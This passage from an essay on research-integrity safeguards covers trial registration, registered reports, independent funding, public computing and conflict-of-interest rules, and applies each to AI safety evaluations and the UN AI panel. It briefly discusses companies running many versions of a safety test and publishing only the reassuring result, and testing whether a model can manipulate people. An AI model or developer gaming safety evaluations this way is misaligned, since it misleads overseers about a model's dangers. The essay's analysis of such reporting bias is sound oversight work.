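Registration deals with selective reporting more directly. Before a clinical trial begins, researchers file a public plan that names the main outcome, the number of patients and often the method of analysis. Anyone can later compare the plan with the published paper and see, for example, that the researchers planned to count deaths but reported heartbeats instead. If no paper appears, anyone can see from the plan that the trial's results are missing.

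Suppose a dangerous AI model fails any one version of a safety test 70% of the time. A company that commits to one version has a 30% chance of a reassuring result. If it runs ten versions and publishes only the best result, the chance that this result is reassuring rises to 97% (1 − 0.7¹⁰), provided the results are independent. Each result would be genuine, but readers would have no way of knowing about the other nine.

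The best-known before-and-after evidence on trial registration comes from Kaplan and Irvin's *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), which examined 55 large heart disease trials, all with US government funding. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000, when registration began, found a significant benefit on the main outcome (57%), compared with two of the 25 published later (8%).

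Registration may not explain all of this very large fall. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which made it harder for a new treatment to do better, and other research standards were changing too. Kaplan and Irvin found that company co-sponsorship did not explain the change, so their study is evidence that registration limits researchers' freedom to pick good results, whoever pays them. Oostrom's work on psychiatric drugs addresses company money more directly, since she found that the funding effect shrank after leading journals began requiring registration.

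Registration also needs someone to compare the plans with the papers. Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals. In 2019 they reported that 58 had discrepancies serious enough for them to write a correction letter. Some journals rejected the letters.

In a stricter version, the registered report, a journal accepts a paper based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but it is hard to believe that honest guesses would be right 96% of the time. Workshops at NeurIPS tried a similar format for machine learning in 2020 and 2021.

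### A registered AI evaluation

For an AI evaluation, the plan would identify the exact model version and list the tasks, the permitted tools, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. It would also say how long testers will spend trying to bring out bad behaviour and which score would count as a warning. Before testing whether Mythos 5.1 could manipulate people, Anthropic would have had to say whether simulated targets were good enough. It could still have called the result inconclusive, but readers would know whether it had doubted the test before seeing the score.

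Publishing the tasks could help someone build a weapon, or let the tasks leak into a model's training data. A company could avoid this by publishing only a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code calculated from the plan's file. If anyone later changed the file, the code would no longer match. An outside evaluator could read the plan confidentially.

Registration is harder to enforce for AI tests than for drug trials because AI tests are quick and private. A drug company can't secretly give a drug to thousands of patients and then register the trial, but an AI company can run a test overnight, look at the score and then register a plan as if it hadn't run the test. Registration would therefore need an outsider who can check the company's computer logs, perhaps one of the evaluators who now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

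A fixed plan also suits some safety work badly. Testers often find dangerous behaviour by improvising, and they shouldn't have to stop because they hadn't registered the idea. Medicine has a workable solution: researchers can explore freely but must label what they find that way as exploratory. Registration also prevents a company from choosing among results, but the company can still register an easy test that it expects to give a favourable one.

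### Separating the funder from the researcher

Industrial selection and distraction both depend on a company choosing whom or what to fund. If someone else makes that choice, the company can pay for the research without steering it. How well this works depends on who chooses.

The Health Effects Institute in Boston has funded research on air pollution since 1980. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry usually each pay about half its core budget. A committee of scientists selects the studies, and a separate committee reviews the results. In 2000 the institute published a reanalysis of two studies that linked fine particles in the air to early deaths. Industry had strongly disputed the studies, but the reanalysis largely confirmed their findings.

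The tobacco companies also had a pooled fund, the Council for Tobacco Research, with a board of scientists. But the companies' lawyers helped choose some projects outside the board's normal process. The companies also all wanted the same result, and pooling money doesn't make research independent in that case.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on keeping advanced AI under control. The project's backers include Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the fund reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute selects the grants, and OpenAI said its contribution would not influence which projects were chosen. This separates the companies from grant decisions, but not completely, because the project's expert advisers included Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's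 safety committee, and the institute relies on companies' cooperation to test their unreleased models. Neither fact shows that a company influenced a grant.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists supported the AI Safety Fund, which was created in 2023. An independent nonprofit ran the fund at first, but it closed, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, took over in 2025. Expert reviewers can still make fair choices under this arrangement, but the companies' association is now responsible for the process.

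Even a fully public fund can repeat a bias that company money created, as in Holman and Bruner's simulation. A fund that wants to correct that bias should therefore look beyond applicants' publication counts.

Public computing addresses researchers' dependence on companies for equipment. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and government-organised panels review most applications for computing time. However, companies donated part of the pilot's resources, sometimes for a purpose they had chosen. Anthropic, for example, offered access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Public computers can free researchers from relying on a company's credits to study models that anyone may download, but can't give them access to unreleased models.

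### Declarations for expert bodies

Governments often rely on expert committees to summarise research, so bias in a committee can affect policy even if each study is sound. In 2025 the UN set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve in a personal capacity. One member is Joelle Barral, a Google DeepMind executive (The Straits Times, *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*).

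The written rules for members are fairly strict. A June 2025 draft (UN, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose their conflicts of interest. The final resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires full disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term. But it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures, and it has no rule for what should happen when a member has a conflict.

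In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) listed its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a founder of eBay. It also said that its members had promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. That promise protects against orders, but unconscious bias in people with a stake in the outcome is probably a greater danger.

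Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) responded within days in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, writing that "naming donors is not the same as managing their influence". The panel's report gives no amounts or conditions for the donations, and no declarations of members' interests. The critics stressed that these omissions were not evidence of capture. The European Medicines Agency publishes each expert's declaration in a searchable database, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps declarations confidential but has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish declarations and have a standing committee review them, with rules on when members must stand aside. They also propose pooling donations so that no country's money pays for a particular piece of work.

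Critics also object that the panel warns about developers testing their own models but relies on developers' evidence for many of its claims about what AI can do. This is a fair criticism of the panel's method, but publishing members' interests wouldn't solve the problem, because much of the relevant evidence comes only from developers. The panel could say which findings outsiders had confirmed.

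The critics also have interests, which they disclose. Dignum sat on the earlier UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and their laboratory has grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation.

In September the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) made a more serious charge, reporting in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest, which is not the same as admitting bias.

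Declarations can't settle a later dispute over the panel's first thematic brief, which was devoted to the attack on Hugging Face and treated it mainly as a failure of alignment. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argued that the attack was a failure of security and oversight at OpenAI, and that the panel should have put more weight on legal liability. A scientist with no company ties could take either view. Rules on standing aside wouldn't help much either, but the panel could publish how it chose the topic and what members disagreed about, as the critics had asked in July.

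The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed stricter limits on industry involvement than the UN later adopted. Companies would have had their own advisory council, and no working group could have included more than three experts with industry ties. The cap would have limited how many votes these experts had while keeping their knowledge, though three well-informed people can still dominate a small group.

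The table gives the effect that each safeguard targets and how good the evidence is that it works.

| Safeguard | Effect it targets | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure by authors | Readers' misplaced trust | Mixed; it can deter avoidable conflicts, but reviewers largely ignore it |
| Registration of methods | Selective reporting and missing results | Fairly strong in medicine; almost untested for AI |
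| Pooled or government-run funds | Companies' choice of topics and researchers | A few case histories, both good and bad |
| Public computing | Dependence on companies' equipment | Plausible, but little direct evidence |
| Declarations and recusal on expert bodies | Bias in summaries and advice | Common practice, with little direct evidence |
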